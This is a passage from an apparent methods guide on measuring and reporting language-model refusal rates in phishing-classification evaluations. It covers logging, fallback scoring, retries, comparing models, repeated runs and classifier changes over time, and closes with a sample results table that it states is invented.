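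That third prompt did well partly because of how Litvak built the test set. The sender and the links shared a domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails, a much higher share than in real mail. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of 100 extra legitimate emails where the domains differed. An evaluator who adjusts the prompt should therefore use separate messages to adjust it and finalize it before the test.

These are differences in labels, and Litvak doesn't count refusals separately. But a prompt that can change the labels this much could also change how often a model refuses, so an evaluation should publish its prompt with its refusal rate.

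### What to save for every call

The program should save the prompt as sent, the raw response, the stop reason, the name of the model that answered and the time. Storage is cheap, and an evaluator may be unable to recover this information later.

Facchini didn't log which model had answered in the first round, in September 2025. A year later, the only evidence of this was the old program and, for three of the four models, billing records. The prompt files from both years had survived and were identical, so Facchini could rule out a changed prompt as the reason GPT-4.1 answered differently the second time.

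Keeping raw responses lets the evaluator correct the parser without rerunning the test. Of Facchini's 248,400 responses, 251 broke the required format, and one fixed rule recovered them all. In one model's run, the malformed responses were concentrated among certain kinds of founder and certain hours, so dropping them would have biased the estimate. The evaluator could only find out that this bias would have been tiny by keeping those responses.

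Recovering labels from unclear replies can also hide refusals. In PhishNChips, the share of replies with a readable verdict ranged from 100% for Qwen 3 to 79.8% for Llama 4 Scout. Litvak had GPT-4o-mini check the ambiguous replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settle the remaining disagreements. If some of those replies were refusals, this procedure could have turned them into labels. A second model used to read unclear replies needs "refused" as an option.

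A model used to score answers may itself refuse. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a small Portuguese-language model, Claude acted as judge and declined to score any answer to two of the six safety questions. The original report averaged the other four without mentioning that two were missing. Printing the number of scored items beside each average would have shown the omission.

The order of the messages also matters. If a program sends all the phishing messages first and the provider suspends the account halfway through, the benign messages will appear to have provoked the refusals. Shuffling the messages spreads refusals caused by a suspension across both classes.

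### Who gets credit for a fallback answer

A fallback answer should count for the service as a whole, but not for the model that declined. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, shows how much this can matter. The company ran Fable 5.1 with two older Claude models as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, 23 of 267 involved a fallback, and the published percentages imply that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

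| Treatment of the 23 tasks | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them normally | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Count them as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Leave them out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

The first score describes what a customer gets with fallback on. The second is a strict score for Fable 5.1 alone. It may be too strict, because a task can involve many requests and the older models may have handled only a few of them. This problem does not arise when each message takes one request, as in phishing classification, because a single model then classifies each message. The third has the usual weakness of an answered-only score.

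Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a single score of 66 on its index and stated that fallback models had produced about 4% of the output. That single score is acceptable for a customer who would use the same setup, but a researcher can't determine from it what Fable 5.1 would have scored by itself. A report with room for two rows should give the scores with and without fallback.

A service that falls back to a second model after a refusal can still leave messages unlabelled. Anthropic's fallback runs only when its safety classifiers trigger it, so it doesn't help when the model writes its own refusal. If the second model has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal. A fast benchmark run could therefore record more refusals than a customer with light traffic would get.

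### Retries and rewording

An evaluator can resend a message after a time-out without distorting the refusal rate, because the model never replied. Facchini allowed up to eight retries for failed calls in the later rounds, and no call used all eight. If the model refuses, the evaluator should keep that first response as the result.

Suppose each new wording had a 40% chance of getting Model A to label a phishing message it had refused to label. Trying up to three new wordings per message would cut the number of refused messages from 50 to about 11, and the refusal rate from 25% to 5.4%. Trying up to ten would bring the rate close to zero. The model would be the same in each case, so the rates would differ only because the evaluator tried more wordings.

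An evaluator can measure how sensitive a model is to prompt wording by writing the alternative wordings in advance, trying all of them on every message, and comparing the refusal rate and accuracy of each. Rewording the prompt only for refused messages produces a score that mixes labels from different prompts, and PhishNChips suggests that results could differ greatly between prompts.

Rewording refused messages is still useful for finding out how well the model would have labelled them. Those labels belong in a separate row, with the number of attempts. The evaluator should also limit the number of attempts, since repeatedly resubmitting malicious content might look like an attack and lead the provider to suspend the account.

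### Comparing models on the messages both answered

Model A labelled 940 messages and Model B labelled all 1,000, so their answered-only scores cover different messages. Scoring both models on only the 940 fixes this. Suppose Model B caught 135 of the 150 phishing messages that Model A answered, and 45 of the 50 that Model A refused. On the shared messages, Model A's recall is 94% and Model B's is 90%.

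This is a fair comparison of their labels on those messages, but it leaves out that Model A gave no label for a quarter of the phishing. The result also depends on which messages Model B got wrong. With the same overall recall of 90%, Model B could have caught only 30 of the 50 messages Model A refused and all 150 of the shared ones, in which case it would have beaten Model A.

Results for messages outside the shared set are also worth reporting. Model B caught 90% of the phishing messages that Model A refused to classify, the same rate as on other phishing messages, which suggests that the refused messages weren't unusually hard.

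A shared set works best for two models. If ten models each refused a different random tenth of the messages, all ten would have labeled only about 35% of them. A single model that refuses a lot can reduce the set to almost nothing, as Fable 5.1 would have done in *EnigmaForge*, where it answered 14 of 600 attempts. With more than two models, it is better to compare them in pairs and give the number of shared messages for each pair.

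### Combining repeated runs

A model can answer the same question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which one model version changed its answer on 2.8% of repeated questions and another on 7.0%. A model can also refuse a question on one run and answer it on the next.

Suppose Model A receives one phishing message five times, answers "phishing" twice and refuses three times. A majority vote over all five replies gives a refusal, while a vote over the labels alone gives a correct answer. It is better to score each run by the planned rule and average the results. Under fail-open scoring the average is 2/5, which estimates the chance that the filter would stop the message if the customer sent it once.

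Alongside the average refusal rate, an evaluation should report how many messages the model refused always, sometimes and never, because the average alone doesn't distinguish consistent refusals from occasional ones. A rate of 25% could mean that the model always refuses 50 of the 200 phishing messages, or that it refuses each of the 200 a quarter of the time. Two retries would leave the rate at 25% in the first case but cut it to about 1.6% in the second.

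Repeating a run adds replies but no new messages. Five runs on 200 phishing messages give 1,000 replies. If the model refuses the same 50 messages each time, its refusal rate is 25%, but treating the replies as 1,000 independent messages would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. The evaluator can avoid this by averaging each message's results across runs and calculating the interval from the 200 averages.

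After an automatic fallback to a second model, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model for about an hour. It recognises a conversation by its opening content, so a repeated message might get an answer from the second model with no new refusal on record. The log still shows the model that answered, which is another reason to save the log.

### How long a refusal rate stays valid

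Anthropic says that it doesn't change the weights behind a model's name, but that the safety classifiers around the model can change. Claude Fable 5's classifiers changed twice within two months of its launch. A cybersecurity update on 1 July 2026 made Fable 5 flag more harmless coding requests, and a biology update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

A refusal rate measured at the June launch could therefore have been too low for coding by July and too high for biology by August, even though the model name stayed the same. The fallback model for biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a score for the whole service can go out of date even if the refusal rate doesn't change.

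The intervention rate can change sharply again with a new version. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The labels a model assigns can also change over time, even when its dated version stays the same. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 a year apart, and the extra investment it recommended for founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Facchini couldn't identify the cause.

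Automated monitoring catches some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method tracks the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, so it could miss a new safety classifier added without changing the model.

A more direct check is to resend a fixed set of messages on a schedule and whenever the provider announces a change. Model A's 200 phishing messages would be enough to detect a large shift. If its refusal rate fell from 25% to 12.5%, the 95% intervals (19.5% to 31.4% before, 8.6% to 17.8% after) would not overlap. A small change could go unnoticed, so every published rate should include the date of the run.

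### A sample results table

Refusal rates, recall and the false positive rate are all shares, so the evaluator can give each a Wilson interval, the kind Litvak used. For a share p of n messages, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Unlike simpler formulas, the Wilson interval gives a sensible range when a model refuses nothing. Model B refused none of the 200 phishing messages, and the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate is 0% to 1.9%.

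These intervals don't cover the uncertainty from refusals, so the table also needs worst-case bounds whenever a model's refusal rate in either class is larger than the gap between the models. To cover both kinds of uncertainty in Model A's recall, the evaluator can use the lower end of the interval for 141 catches out of 200 and the upper end of the interval for 191, which widens the range from 70.5–95.5% to 63.8–97.6%.

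The models, settings and causes of refusal in this table are invented. The numbers in parentheses after a rate are its 95% interval. F1 has no interval because it isn't a simple proportion, and calculating one would require repeatedly resampling the messages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Date and order | 1 December 2026, shuffled | 1 December 2026, shuffled |
| Prompt | Published in full | Same as Model A |
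| Access tier and fallback | Standard, fallback off | Standard, fallback off |
| Attempts per message | One, plus up to three after time-outs | One, plus up to three after time-outs |
| Coverage | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Refusals written by the model | 36 | 0 |
| Provider blocks | 24 | 0 |
| Other missing predictions | 0 | 0 |
| Phishing messages refused | 25.0% (19.5–31.4%) | 0% (0–1.9%) |
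| Benign messages refused | 1.25% (0.7–2.3%) | 0% (0–0.5%) |
| Recall, answered-only | 94.0% (89.0–96.8%) | 90.0% (85.1–93.4%) |
| False positive rate, answered-only | 2.0% (1.3–3.3%) | 3.0% (2.0–4.4%) |
| Recall, fail-open (planned score) | 70.5% (63.8–76.4%) | 90.0% (85.1–93.4%) |
| False positive rate, fail-open | 2.0% (1.2–3.2%) | 3.0% (2.0–4.4%) |
| F1, fail-open | 79.0% | 89.1% |
| Worst-case bounds on recall | 70.5% to 95.5% | No refusals |
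| Worst-case bounds on false positive rate | 2.00% to 3.25% | No refusals |
| Recall on the 150 phishing messages both labelled | 94.0% (89.0–96.8%) | 90.0% (84.2–93.8%) |
| Recall with Model B as fallback | 93.0% (88.6–95.8%) | Not applicable |
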